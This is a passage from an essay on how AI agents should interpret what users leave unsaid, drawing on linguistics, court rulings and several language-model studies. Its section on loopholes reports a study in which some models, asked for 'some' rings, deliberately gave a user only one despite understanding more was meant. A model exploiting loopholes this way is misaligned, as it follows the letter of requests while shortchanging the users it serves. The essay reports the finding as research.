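This is surprising, because "Delete some of the old logs" suggests the opposite, that the agent should not delete them all. The difference comes from what each sentence leaves room for. Let S be "at least one button gets pressed", let A be "all of them get pressed", and let R mean "the instructions require that". If the listener denies both "One has to press all of them" and "One must not press all of them", the result is

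R(S) ∧ ¬R(A) ∧ ¬R(¬A)

Denying both alternatives is consistent here, though it would be contradictory for a plain "some", because rules can require something, forbid it or do neither. The instructions require pressing at least one button and leave open whether to press the rest.

Wishes have the same three possibilities, since a user may want all of the old logs deleted, want some of them kept, or have no preference. "Delete some of the old logs" conveys "not all" only because the agent assumes that the user has a preference. That assumption is usually safe when the files are the user's own, but much less safe when the user is passing on somebody else's rules, because rules often don't cover a given point. If a user writes "Company policy is that we delete some of the old logs every quarter", the agent has no reason to think that deleting all of them would break the policy.

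### Why the stakes and the question matter

The inference in the bomb example doesn't arise for every requirement. Schwarz and Wagner compare it with "You're required to buy some of the furniture." The reply "No! We are not allowed to buy all of it" sounds odd. They suggest that without more context nobody would wonder whether buying all of it is banned, so the speaker implies nothing by not mentioning a ban. The reply sounds better if somebody has first said, "Tell me exactly what we have to do," and a reply like this sounds better still when the subject is a bomb.

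We can express this explanation with the formula above. Suppose that before anyone speaks, there is a 20% chance that the instructions forbid going all the way. In a casual conversation about furniture, a speaker who knew of such a ban might still leave it out nine times out of ten, so the speaker's silence only lowers the chance of a ban to about 18%. Someone explaining how to defuse a bomb would hardly ever leave out a fatal mistake. If they left it out one time in twenty, their silence would lower the chance of a ban to about 1%.

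High stakes therefore make silence more informative, but they also make a wrong inference more harmful. An agent can conclude that an action is probably allowed and still have good reason not to take it. For example, if pressing a few buttons is enough, a 1% chance of an explosion is a good reason not to press every button.

Only the stakes the speaker knows about matter to this inference. Suppose the folder of old logs contains the only copy of records that an auditor will ask for. A user who knew that would certainly mention it, but one who had forgotten would type the same short request as someone with nothing to lose, so the agent would be wrong to treat the user's silence as a sign that the records don't matter.

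As with the children who brush their teeth, the question being answered also determines which omissions count. If the agent asks "What should the spreadsheet contain?" and the user replies "Names, email addresses and phone numbers", the list is presumably complete. If the agent asks "What do you need first?" and gets the same reply, the user may still want postal addresses. In neither case can the agent infer who may use the button, since neither question was about that. Many instructions don't answer any question, so the agent has to guess what question the user had in mind. A user who sends a long list of columns is probably trying to describe the whole file, while one who sends a hurried message about one missing column probably isn't.

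### What American courts infer from a list

Judges often have to interpret instructions whose authors they can't consult, and they have an old rule about omissions, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which means roughly that naming one thing excludes others. Applied without limit, the rule would treat every omission as deliberate. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal Co.* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress had left something out on purpose or had not thought of it.

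A 1992 law told the Commissioner of Social Security to assign each retired coal miner, before October 1, 1993, to a company that would help pay for the miner's health benefits. The Commissioner missed the deadline for about 10,000 people. Several companies that had received 600 of the late assignments argued that these were invalid. One of their arguments relied on the law's provision for correcting mistaken assignments, which had no time limit. They said this was the only exception to the deadline, because Congress had not written one for first assignments that were late.

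The companies lost six to three. The majority held that naming one case excludes another only if it is fair to suppose that Congress "considered the unnamed possibility and meant to say no to it". For the rule to apply, the items the law mentions must belong to an "associated group or series", so that leaving one out looks deliberate. Corrections after an appeal and late first assignments don't form such a group. There was also good evidence that Congress had never imagined the deadline would pass with the work unfinished. As late as 1995, officials were telling Congress that they had made all the assignments on time. The majority called this a "case unprovided for" and decided it by the law's purpose, which was to make as many companies as possible pay for their own retirees.

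Courts still use the rule within these limits. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2015) quotes a ruling that calls the rule "somewhat 'beleaguered'" but still compelling where the items form a group. The passage also says that when Congress lists exceptions to a general ban, courts should not assume others exist without evidence for them.

The test works quite well on the request for a spreadsheet. Names, email addresses and phone numbers form an obvious group, and postal addresses belong to it, so the user probably left them out on purpose. Closed accounts and permission to use the button don't belong in a list of contact details, so the agent shouldn't infer anything from their absence. The advice about exceptions also applies to instructions. If a user says "Don't delete anything except temporary files and caches", the agent shouldn't add a third exception.

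But the test doesn't solve the problem of choosing alternatives, because someone still has to decide which items "go together". A judge does that by knowing how people ordinarily group things. A date of birth belongs with a phone number if the user was thinking of everything on the customer's record, but not if they were thinking of ways to get in touch.

The majority also drew an inference from silence. They reasoned that if Congress had meant the deadline to end the Commissioner's power, which would be a surprising result, it would have said so more clearly. The companies argued that an unstated exception doesn't exist, and the majority that an unstated bar doesn't, so both used the same form of reasoning to reach opposite conclusions. People usually mention what is surprising and leave out what isn't, which favours the majority. In the formula, a surprising wish has a low m.

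Justice Scalia's dissent offers an equally useful comparison for thinking about agents. If a landowner authorises somebody to cut Christmas trees "before December 15", nobody thinks the person can go on cutting in January. Scalia argued that where the law is silent, a private body may act but a government agency may not, because an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it.

An instruction to an AI agent can create a duty or give a permission. "Send the invoices by Friday" creates a duty, so an agent that misses the deadline should still send them on Saturday, as the majority would expect. "You can use my card until Friday" gives a permission, and an agent that is still spending on Saturday is in the tree cutter's position. The hard cases combine the two, such as "Delete the old backups by Friday." Scalia thought the authority to cut would end on the date even if the contract also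 required the cutter to cut every tree by then. His reading seems safer for actions that can't be undone.

### What goes without saying to a machine

Neither side in that case said much about details left out because they are obvious. Rachel Sterken and James Kirkpatrick, two philosophers of language, discuss such omissions in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, an article on how well AI systems follow the practices of human conversation. They use an example associated with the philosopher John Searle. Someone who hears "cut the cake" knows to use a knife and not a lawnmower, although the speaker mentions neither. On this view, listeners rely on practical abilities they bring to the conversation and don't infer the knife by considering what the speaker might have said.

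If that is right, a theory of alternatives is the wrong tool for this sort of omission. The agent needs to know how people cut cakes, not whether "cut the cake with a knife" was too long to count as an alternative or too much effort to say.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that a prompt, the text a user types to an AI system, has to make a request and describe the background at the same time. So people write prompts that spell out the system's role, the audience and the tone. They would rarely do this with a colleague, because each remark in a conversation adds to a background that the speakers build together and can correct as they go.

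This affects what a user's silence means. Suppose the request for an export button comes with three reminders: keep the existing tests passing, match the style of the other buttons, and don't rename any functions. Most programmers would do these things without being told. Users probably give reminders like these because of what went wrong last time. The list was never meant to be complete, so an agent would be mistaken to treat the lack of a reminder about access as deliberate.

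Sometimes an instruction seems to omit something only because the agent no longer has the message in which the user said it. Sterken and Kirkpatrick point out that a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the earliest parts of a long conversation may drop out. Developers can have the model carry forward a summary instead, but the summary may leave out details that mattered to the user. Suppose a user says in the morning that closed accounts should never appear in any export, and asks for the button in the afternoon. If the first message has dropped out, the agent sees a request that doesn't mention closed accounts, and any inference from that omission will be worthless because the user did mention them. An agent that works from a summary should therefore be slower to infer anything from what is missing, or should search the full record first if it can.

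The article proposes eleven criteria for a good conversational partner. They include keeping track of shared assumptions and of the question under discussion, and letting users see how the system understands the context. A user could ask "What do you think my goal is here?" and correct the answer. Meeting these criteria would help with all three kinds of omission, but they are goals and don't give a method for deciding which unsaid options an agent should consider. The article also suggests that the design of current language models may prevent them from ever fully meeting the criteria. It supports this with philosophical argument and invented examples rather than tests.

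### Following the words on purpose

Even when an agent knows what the user meant, it can, like a person, do something else that fits the words. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) begins with a mother who told her daughter that she didn't want to see anything on the floor when she got back, and returned to find the toys in a heap on the bed. Another child, told to "do some reading", read one sentence.

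The researchers surveyed 260 parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18, after explaining what they meant by a loophole. According to the parents, 60% of the children used loopholes or had done so in the past. The 62 children who had stopped began at an average age of 5.6, used loopholes most at 7.4 and stopped at 9.3. These figures depend on parents correctly telling loopholes from honest misunderstandings. Some parents reported loopholes at age two, but the researchers think these were probably mistakes.

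In a second study, 55 adults read short stories in which a parent asked for something and the child obeyed, refused or found a loophole. The adults rated the consequences on a scale from 0 to 3. They expected a loophole to get the child into less trouble than refusal, by 0.65 points, and to seem funnier to the parent. In a pilot study with 20 children aged 4 to 10, both the younger and the older half also expected less trouble for a loophole than for refusal. One of the older children explained that the girl in the story had done what her mother said but "not exactly what her mom meant".

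A listener who exploits a loophole, unlike one who misunderstands, knows what the speaker wants. Bridgers and colleagues propose a model of this, which they hadn't yet tested. It starts with the same reasoning about the speaker as the rational speech act model, which the listener uses to work out what the speaker wants. If doing that would suit the listener badly, they consider the other possible readings and favour those that would suit them better. The alternatives are meanings the speaker could have had, and the listener chooses among them by usefulness rather than likelihood.

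Many loopholes exploit something the speaker left out because it was obvious. *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) describes a teenager playing loud music whose mother says "put some headphones on!" The teenager puts the headphones on and leaves the music playing out loud. The mother didn't say that the sound should come through the headphones, since nobody would need to be told, but the teenager treats that omission as permission to keep playing the music out loud.

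Parece and colleagues also found that people don't always judge loopholes more leniently than refusals. They showed 360 adults stories about other adults and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how much trouble the behaviour would cause. Half read about harmless matters, such as a man who stops bouncing a ball in the kitchen and starts bouncing it in the living room. They expected loopholes to cause 1.1 points less trouble than refusal. The other half read about moral wrongs. In one story, a man has taken a package from a neighbour's porch, and when his friend tells him to put it back, he does so and takes a different one. Here the difference was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance. In a second experiment, 150 people compared loopholes and refusals directly. In the moral stories, they again didn't judge loopholes more leniently than refusal, but they didn't judge them more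 harshly either.

Language models can behave in the same way. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of some object, such as gold rings, as possible while complying with the user's request. The user then asked for "some". When asked in a separate test whether the user wanted one object or more than one, every model except a few of the smallest always answered more than one. Yet Llama-3.1-70B, which got this right every time, gave the user a single object in 318 of 480 trials. It did so even when it had 10,000. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than one.

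These models are old now, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Comparing the models is still useful because they understood the request equally well but acted on it differently. Llama had already identified the right reading, so a better theory of alternatives wouldn't have changed what it did.

It is less clear that Llama did anything wrong. The researchers' own instructions gave the model the goal of keeping the rings and also required it to comply with the user. Giving away one ring arguably satisfies both. A shop assistant whose manager had said "give away as few free samples as you can, but don't refuse anyone" might do the same. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the example also differs from the usual one. It depends on the contrast between "one" and "more than one", not on the inference from "some" to "not all".

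### Defaults for what nobody said

A developer can reduce the need for such inferences by deciding in advance what a system should do when nobody has given an instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, does this with defaults. Unlike the document's fixed rules, these can be overridden by developers or users, and the document describes them as helpful in many cases but not right for everyone.

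OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if a user asks the model to roast them, it should generally do so despite the company's policy against abusive language, because the user has more authority than the policy in this case. A user who says nothing about roasting gets ordinary politeness. This example is hard to reconcile with Sterken and Kirkpatrick's claim that a user can't persuade a language model to be sarcastic without breaking through its safeguards.

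A default handles that silence without any inference about the user. The model doesn't need to suppose that the user thought about being roasted and decided against it. Defaults therefore suit things that people never thought about, which the standard derivation can't deal with. They work less well for deliberate omissions, because a user who left something out on purpose might want the opposite of the default.

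A default also doesn't show that someone wants its result. In the coal case, a provision set out who would pay for miners without an assigned company, and the companies argued that Congress had thereby chosen this arrangement for miners who hadn't been assigned by the deadline. The majority replied that the provision only made sure that somebody would pay, and that a rule made "for want of something better" doesn't forbid something better. Similarly, an agent's default of exporting every record in the database doesn't show that this user wants closed accounts in the file.

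Where instructions conflict, OpenAI tells its models to prioritise the "letter and spirit" of those with higher authority. That counts against exploiting loopholes, at least in instructions from the company or a developer, because exploiting one means following the letter of an instruction but not its spirit. But to follow the spirit, a model must first work out what it is, which requires some view of what else the author could have said and why they didn't say it.

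Suppose a developer sets up an assistant for an online shop with the instruction "Answer questions about orders, refunds and returns." A customer then asks when a parcel will arrive. Deliveries belong naturally with orders, refunds and returns, so by the courts' test the developer may have left them out on purpose, perhaps because a courier company answers those questions. Or the developer may have thought that "orders" obviously covered deliveries. A default of helping when the instructions don't forbid it would let the assistant answer, but only if the developer hasn't already decided the matter. The assistant still has to work out whether the developer considered deliveries and rejected them, and neither the preference for letter and spirit nor the use of defaults settles that.

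## Can a language model supply suitable alternatives?

To work out why the shop's developer didn't mention deliveries, the assistant needs some idea of what else the developer might have typed. The calculations in earlier sections all started from a short, hand-written list of alternatives, such as "some", "all" and "some but not all". Nobody can write such a list in advance for every instruction a user might give. Katzir's operations generate far too many alternatives to be usable, even for short sentences.

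Researchers who model conversation have usually written their lists of alternatives themselves or, less often, collected them from experimental participants. The first method covers only the examples the researchers thought of, and the second is slow and expensive. A newer method is to ask a language model what people might say and then reason over its answers. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) built three systems that work this way and tested many of their parts separately.

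### Proposers, evaluators and selectors

Their systems contain three kinds of module. A proposer is a language model that generates alternatives, either sentences a speaker could have used or meanings a speaker could have had. An evaluator, usually also a language model, judges each alternative, for example on whether it is true or how complicated it is. A selector is ordinary program code that applies a fixed rule to those judgements. For the log request, a proposer might offer "Delete all of the old logs", an evaluator would judge whether that is stronger than what the user typed, and if it is, a selector would deny it.

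The first system had to describe a scene so that nobody could confuse it with one, four or eight similar scenes. A typical scene had a blue floor, a blue wall and a large blue pill in the middle. The proposer wrote four or eight sentences, each mentioning one detail, and the evaluator judged which scenes each sentence was true of. If a sentence was false of all the other scenes, the system stopped. Otherwise the proposer added a detail to the best sentences and the system tried again, for at most five rounds.

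With four or eight similar scenes, this method worked better than a single request to the same language model, GPT-3.5. With only one similar scene, there was no clear difference. Proposing eight sentences per round was no better than proposing four. The evaluator was weaker than the proposer. It often failed to recognise that a description already picked out the right scene, so the system kept adding details. In a separate test on 51 pairs of sentences, the evaluator was right 82% of the time. The proposer also made mistakes, and in late rounds it occasionally invented details, such as a small dent in a wall.

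The second system interpreted sentences. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests an ordinary killing, while "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests something less direct. The basic cost-based model can't explain this contrast between sentences with the same literal meaning. The proposer generated three natural ways to express each of two possible readings, one typical and one unusual, without access to the speaker's sentence. If the evaluator found any expression of a reading simpler than the speaker's sentence, the selector ruled out that reading. It then chose the more typical of the remaining readings. This procedure resembles Schwarz and Wagner's blocking rule, with a language model supplying the alternative sentences.

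On 15 short stories, the system chose the expected reading about 80% of the time for both plain and roundabout sentences. A language model given a single prompt almost always chose the typical reading, so it was nearly perfect on the plain sentences and nearly always wrong on the roundabout ones. The researchers discarded runs in which the system had ruled out both readings, so the 80% figure may be slightly too high.

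The third system handled a wider range of implicatures. In one story, you ask Betsy how your friend Alex did in a talent show, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." She presumably means that the performance was dull. The system checked the reply against a list of Grice's maxims and picked the most plausible violation. A proposer then suggested four readings that might explain the violation. Another evaluator matched each reading to one of four answers written by the researchers, and the system chose the answer with the most matches.

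The researchers ran this system on 140 items with three language models. They compared it with a single prompt and with a version that skipped the maxims and proposed readings directly. The table shows how much the full system multiplied the odds of choosing the expected answer.

| Language model | Compared with a single prompt | Compared with skipping the maxims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
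| GPT-4o | 0.9, no clear difference | 1.2, no clear difference |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 0.9, no clear difference |
| All three | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from proposing several readings and taking a vote. When the maxims were replaced with irrelevant statements, such as that the answer "is relevant to building a house", the system still did better overall than a single prompt. The extra steps did not improve accuracy with GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models. These models are all old now, and a current one would need the extra steps even less.

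Besides accuracy, the researchers measured how well each system's spread of answers predicted the choices of 285 people, who had picked among the same four answers for the new stories. Overall, the full system predicted those choices much better than a single prompt did, but not with GPT-4o. GPT-4o appeared to choose the expected answer more often than people did, which raises its accuracy but makes it a worse model of how people interpret these remarks.

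### Are the proposals good enough?

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that language models propose more reliably than they evaluate, especially when they have to judge something formal. The clearest evidence comes from asking whether a reply violated each maxim. People most often said that it didn't, but the GPT-3.5 evaluator found violations almost everywhere, even in straightforward answers. Evaluators did better on questions that people also find easy. One evaluator correctly chose the more typical of two situations in 92.5% of 62 cases. Accuracy in judging truth was 82%, but the tests are too small to establish that the model finds typicality easier to judge than truth.

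The evidence for the proposers is mixed. In one study, 34 people rated sentences from the second system about as natural as those the researchers had written for the same situations. In another, 108 people rated readings from the third system about as highly as the researchers' own correct readings, and 11 points higher than the wrong ones on a 100-point scale. However, 83% of these participants failed the attention check, which asked them to move sliders to stated positions. The researchers included everyone in their analysis and report a similar pattern without those who failed, but that leaves only about 18 people.

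Ratings like these also can't show whether a list of alternatives is suitable, because the list may omit the one that matters even if every sentence on it is natural. Suppose a proposer offers ten good paraphrases of "Delete some of the old logs" but not "Delete all of the old logs". People would rate all ten highly, and an agent that reasoned from them would have no grounds for inferring "not all". A better test would check how often the list includes the alternatives behind inferences that people are known to draw. Hu and colleagues came closer to this when they compared how expected an alternative was with how often people drew the inference.

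### Fifty things the teacher might have said

A list can also be unsuitable because it contains too many alternatives of one kind. *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) extends the rational speech act model to irony and other figurative language. The listener in this model considers both what the speaker means and which rhetorical strategy the speaker may be using. In one of the paper's stories, a teacher says of a new student who did badly in an entrance exam, "This one is really sharp."

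To get the alternatives, the researchers gave a small language model the story up to the opening quotation mark and had it write 50 continuations. This produced other remarks the teacher might have made, such as "Her scores were well below average." A second model estimated the probability of each of four readings. The table gives the average probability of the correct reading over 50 test stories, half of them ironic. The prior is how likely each reading seemed from the story alone.

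| Version of the listener | Ignoring the 50 alternatives | Using them | Using them without the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rhetorical strategies | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Strategies weighted by probability | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Most probable strategy only | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

Using the alternatives raised the score slightly in two versions, but the last column shows that the prior was responsible. Without the prior, a listener that considered what else the teacher might have said did much worse than one that didn't. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues attribute this to the alternatives, most of which were literal ways of saying what the teacher really meant.

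A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose there are two readings, that the student is clever and that she isn't. A listener who ignores alternatives gives "not clever" a probability of 0.8 on hearing the remark. Suppose also that 40 of the 50 alternatives plainly express "not clever" and the other 10 plainly express "clever", that λ is 1 and that all the sentences take equal effort to say. A teacher who thinks the student isn't clever then makes the actual remark with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 40), which is 0.0196. A teacher who thinks she is clever makes it with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 10), which is also 0.0196. Because the remark is equally likely under both readings, the listener learns nothing from it about which one is right.

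| Alternatives meaning "not clever" | Alternatives meaning "clever" | "Not clever", without the prior | "Not clever", with a prior of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 45 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

In the middle row, the prior exactly cancels the effect of the alternatives, so the listener's beliefs end up unchanged. This is also the result one would expect if the language model wrote continuations for each reading in proportion to how likely that reading seemed. Eight paraphrases of "some but not all" caused the same problem for the cost-based model, but here the language model wrote the paraphrases without anyone intending it.

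The researchers suggest generating alternatives for each reading separately, which would give something like the balanced first row. The system that interpreted the sheriff's death already did this, with three sentences per reading. But this requires a list of readings first. In both studies the researchers wrote that list themselves, while an agent that has just received an instruction has to come up with the readings as well as the alternatives.

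### When a longer list helps

*On the Same Wavelength?* tested guessing as well as giving clues. Each clue stood for a number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold. One person gave "early winter" as a clue for 70, and people who saw it guessed 76 on average.

The researchers had a language model write a set of candidate clues, estimated where a listener would place each one, and favoured those that would lead to the right number. When a language model did the guessing, clues chosen from 32 candidates were consistently better than clues chosen from 10. When people did the guessing, their average error was 11.9 with clues chosen from 32 candidates, 15.5 when the model simply gave a clue, and 9.0 with clues written by people.

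Alternatives hardly mattered for guessing. The researchers generated one alternative clue for each possible number and found no significant improvement from generating more. They also gave models alternatives written by stronger or weaker models. Qwen3 32B had an average error of 10.1 with its own alternatives and 9.9 with those of a model one eighth its size. The researchers think the models' guesses were already so concentrated on a few numbers that considering other clues could hardly change them. The models also sometimes compared possible clues in their written reasoning without being told to.

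No single number of alternatives is right for every case. More candidates help a speaker, but a listener's conclusion depends on how the whole list is divided among different meanings, so 50 alternatives that nearly all mean the same thing can be worse than none.

### Alternatives that share the speaker's goal

The balance depends partly on what the language model knows when it writes the list. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair, 2026) compared two kinds of alternative sentence. Its example is "My boss confirmed that we were absolutely crazy." A speaker with the same goal could have ended the sentence with "we were completely irrational", while a speaker with a different goal could have ended it with "the meeting has been rescheduled", which fits the opening words just as well.

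They took sentences from recorded telephone conversations and cut each one after its main verb. GPT-4o then wrote ten paraphrases of the real ending, and thirty other endings without access to the real one. Its prompt included none of the earlier conversation for ten of those thirty, one remark for another ten, and as much as would fit for the rest. The researchers measured the surprisal of every ending with GPT-2. If speakers prefer what is easy to say, the real ending should often have lower surprisal than all the alternatives.

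| Alternative endings | Real ending had the lowest surprisal | Real ending was the shortest | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal as the speaker | 53.4% | 28.6% | 16.5% |
| Written without regard to the goal | 15.2% | 26.6% | 7.2% |

A second analysis compared endings in pairs. The preference for low surprisal was about seven times stronger among endings with the same goal, and there was no clear preference for shorter endings among them.

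This is useful evidence about cost, which Bergen and colleagues assumed rises with the number of words. People seem to choose familiar wording over shorter wording with the same meaning. Part of the effect may come from the method, though, because a paraphrase that has to keep the opening words, preserve the meaning and differ from nine others is likely to sound more awkward than what the person said. GPT-4o also failed to write ten paraphrases for most of the sentences, so the researchers kept only 309 of the original 1,342.

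To interpret "Delete some of the old logs", an agent needs alternatives such as "Delete all of the old logs", which keeps the subject but changes what the user wants done. Paraphrases such as "Delete a few of the old logs" share the user's goal, so the agent can't learn from them what the user decided against. It would also have to know the goal before it could ask for them. A list written without regard to the goal might contain "Delete the duplicate photos", which the user didn't say because they were thinking about logs. To find useful alternatives, the agent could ask the language model for other answers to the question the user was answering. It would have to identify that question first, but the conversation should help. Utting and colleagues found that GPT-4o's unprompted endings matched the speaker's goal more often when the model was given more of what came before.

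### Does sampling remove the need for a limit?

On one view, a language model can supply suitable alternatives because it gives almost every sentence some probability. Nobody has to exclude "some but not all" by hand, since each alternative counts in proportion to how likely people are to say it. This is the third view, with a cost that can be measured. In the earlier log example, giving "some but not all" a cost of 2 assumes that, other things being equal, people are about a seventh as likely to choose it as "all". A language model can supply a figure like that for any pair of phrases in any conversation.

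The other answer is that the model's distribution is itself a limit, which nobody has stated. An agent that samples a list sees only what happens to come up. If each sample is independent, an alternative that makes up a share p of the model's answers appears at least once in n samples with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of the model's answers | 10 samples | 32 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
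| 10% | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

An alternative that the model would give one time in a hundred is more likely than not to be missing even from 50 samples. A low temperature can make rare alternatives even rarer, because it shifts probability towards the most likely next words. Tsvilodub and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 0.1, at which a word that was half as likely as another becomes about a thousand times less likely than the other.

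The prompts also set complexity limits in plain English. In the scene experiment, the prompt told the proposer to mention one detail at a time, which the researchers describe as an approximation of the cost of speaking. For the sheriff, the prompt asked for "concise natural expressions". These limits may be sensible, but somebody chose them, and different limits would have produced a different list.

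The second answer seems right for any system that works from a finite list. It is less clear whether this limit is principled. Once a developer has chosen a model, a prompt and a temperature, the rule is fixed before anyone looks at a new case, and its predictions can be tested. For example, a phrase should become more probable right after someone uses it, so "some but not all" should then compete more strongly with "some". Waldon and Degen found no sign of this for "some" in their picture task. If a language model's list did change this way, an agent that relied on it would draw the inference less often than people do.

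But the rule may also depend on the inferences it is supposed to explain. Language models learn from text by people who already understand "some" as "not all", and who say "all" when they mean it. If "some but not all" is rare in that text, that may be because "some" usually conveys the same thing. A linguist who used its rarity to explain the inference would then be reasoning in a circle, much as with Horn's scales. This matters less to someone building an agent, who mainly needs the right list and can do without an explanation of why it is right. Still, replacing the language model with a newer one changes the limit without anyone deciding to change it.

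### When the user would have said something else

A limit on an instruction's meaning that is learned from many people's text may not fit the person giving the instruction. Suppose a user tells an agent, "Archive the March logs." System administrators often mention compression in requests like this, so the model's list of alternatives includes many sentences like "Compress and archive the March logs." The agent concludes that the user considered compression and decided against it. But a user who isn't an administrator may never have thought of mentioning it.

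The formula for silence shows how large the error can be. In one example, the probability that the user wants compression is 0.5 before the request. If the model's list implies that users who want compression leave it unsaid only one time in ten, the agent lowers that probability to 0.09 after the request. If this user would leave it unsaid 19 times in 20, the probability should be 0.49, so the agent is confident that the user rejected compression when it has learned almost nothing from the silence.

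The opposite mismatch makes the agent miss a decision that the user did make. Suppose the user is an administrator who nearly always asks for compression when they want it, but the model's list reflects people who seldom mention it. The agent gives compression a probability of 0.49 when it should be 0.09, and may compress files that the user deliberately left uncompressed. These are mistakes about the choice set, like the robot's mistakes about what the person with the coffee could do, but they are harder to notice because nobody wrote this set down.

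Generating more alternatives gives a more accurate picture of what the language model expects people to say, but it doesn't correct either mistake, since those expectations may still be wrong about this user. *On the Same Wavelength?* shows that having the same model check the list may not help either. Qwen3 32B wrote clues by comparing 32 candidates, and three listeners then guessed from those clues. The table gives each listener's average error.

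| Listener | With Qwen's clues | With people's clues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama3 70B | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 11.6 | 9.0 |

Qwen interpreted its own clues more accurately than people's, but people did better with clues from other people than with Qwen's. A developer who tested Qwen's clues only on Qwen would have concluded that they were better than human ones. An agent that used one model both to guess what a user might have said and to check those guesses could be misled in the same way.

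The mismatch is probably worst for people whose way of speaking is rare in the training text. Utting and colleagues warn that language models may be poor at simulating alternatives for such speakers. Tsvilodub and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether a model's proposals represent an average over the people in its training data, a mixture of different people, or something else. An average could be a poor guide to both the administrator and the novice.

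An agent that has worked with a user before can at least look for signs that the language model's alternatives differ from the ones that user considers. It could have the model propose what a user might say in each earlier situation, then check how often the proposals include something close to the user's actual request. If they rarely do, the agent has little reason to think that this user considered the other sentences the model proposed.

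## When to act on one reading, cover several, or ask

Suppose an agent has worked out, as well as it can, what a user might mean by "Delete the old logs." It has several alternative readings, each with a rough probability. A reading is something the user could have meant that is precise enough to act on. The instruction is underspecified because it leaves open something that affects whether the user gets what they wanted, so the agent has to decide how to proceed.

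An AI system can act on the most likely reading, do something that suits several readings, state an assumption and go ahead, or ask. The choice should depend on the consequences of a mistake as well as how likely each reading is, so a fixed threshold, such as asking whenever the best reading is less than 90% likely, is not enough. An agent that is 60% sure which shade of blue a user wants in a chart should probably just pick one, but it may still need to ask when it is 98% sure which backups to erase permanently.

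### What a question is worth

A better rule comes from decision theory. It says to ask only if the answer is likely to improve the result by more than the question costs. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of asking question a roughly as

V(a) = E_o[ max_y E(U(y) | a, o) ] − max_y E(U(y))

Here o is the user's answer, y is the system's action, and U(y) is how good that action is for the user. The first term is the best result the system could expect after each possible answer, averaged over the answers. The second is the best result it can expect without asking. If every answer would lead to the same action, asking has no value, however unsure the system is.

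In the log example, "old" might mean older than 30 days or older than 90. The scores below are invented. A perfect result scores 10, and asking a question subtracts one point because it takes the user's time and attention.

| What the user wants | Agent deletes logs over 30 days old | Agent deletes logs over 90 days old |
|---|---|---|
| Logs over 30 days old gone | 10 | 7 |
| Only logs over 90 days old gone | 6 | 10 |
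| Logs over 30 days old gone, except those from an outage two months ago | −90 | 7 |

Suppose the agent has thought only of the first two rows and gives them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. Deleting at 30 days has an expected score of 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 6 = 9.2, and deleting at 90 days has 7.6. Asking about the cut-off would guarantee a 10, a gain of 10 − 9.2 = 0.8. This gain is smaller than the penalty for asking, so the agent should delete the logs at 30 days without asking.

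Now the agent also thinks of the outage, and moves 2% of probability from the first row to the third. The expected score for deleting at 30 days falls to 0.78 × 10 + 0.20 × 6 + 0.02 × (−90) = 7.2. Deleting at 90 days still scores 7.6 and becomes the best action, since it removes only files that nobody wants under any of the three readings. But a question that identified the right reading would be worth 10 − 7.6 = 2.4, so the agent should ask, even though it is still 78% sure of the first reading. It should ask whenever the outage reading has a probability above 1 in 500.

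The agent also has to choose which question to ask.

| Question | Uncertainty removed (bits) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "Older than 30 days, or older than 90?" | 0.72 | 0.4 |
| "Are there any you need to keep?" | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| "Which of these three do you mean?" | 0.86 | 2.4 |

Some systems pick the question that should remove the most uncertainty. Such a system would ask about the cut-off rather than the outage, even though only the outage is worth asking about. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make this objection in general terms in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, and propose a method, REVOIR, that estimates the value of each question instead.

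REVOIR also accounts for the user correcting the agent afterwards, which can favour acting first. Suppose the agent moves the logs to a recycling folder, so that any mistake is only a nuisance and scores 8. Deleting at 30 days then has an expected score of 9.56, and asking a question can raise that by at most 0.44. The agent should act and say what it assumed, as long as the user is likely to read the message before the folder empties. When deletion is permanent, stating the assumption helps only if the agent waits for a reply before deleting, which amounts to asking a question.

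### Readings the agent did not think of

The agent found it worth asking whether to keep any logs only because its list of readings included the outage. With only the first two readings, it would expect every user to answer "No", so it would calculate that the question is worth nothing and wouldn't ask it, even when the user needs the outage logs.

REVOIR has the same limitation. A language model proposes the readings and scores how well each fits the conversation. The method then simulates the answers that users with those readings would give. A reading the model doesn't propose has no effect on the decision, however harmful overlooking it would be. A short list of samples will often leave out an unlikely reading, just as it leaves out unlikely alternative sentences.

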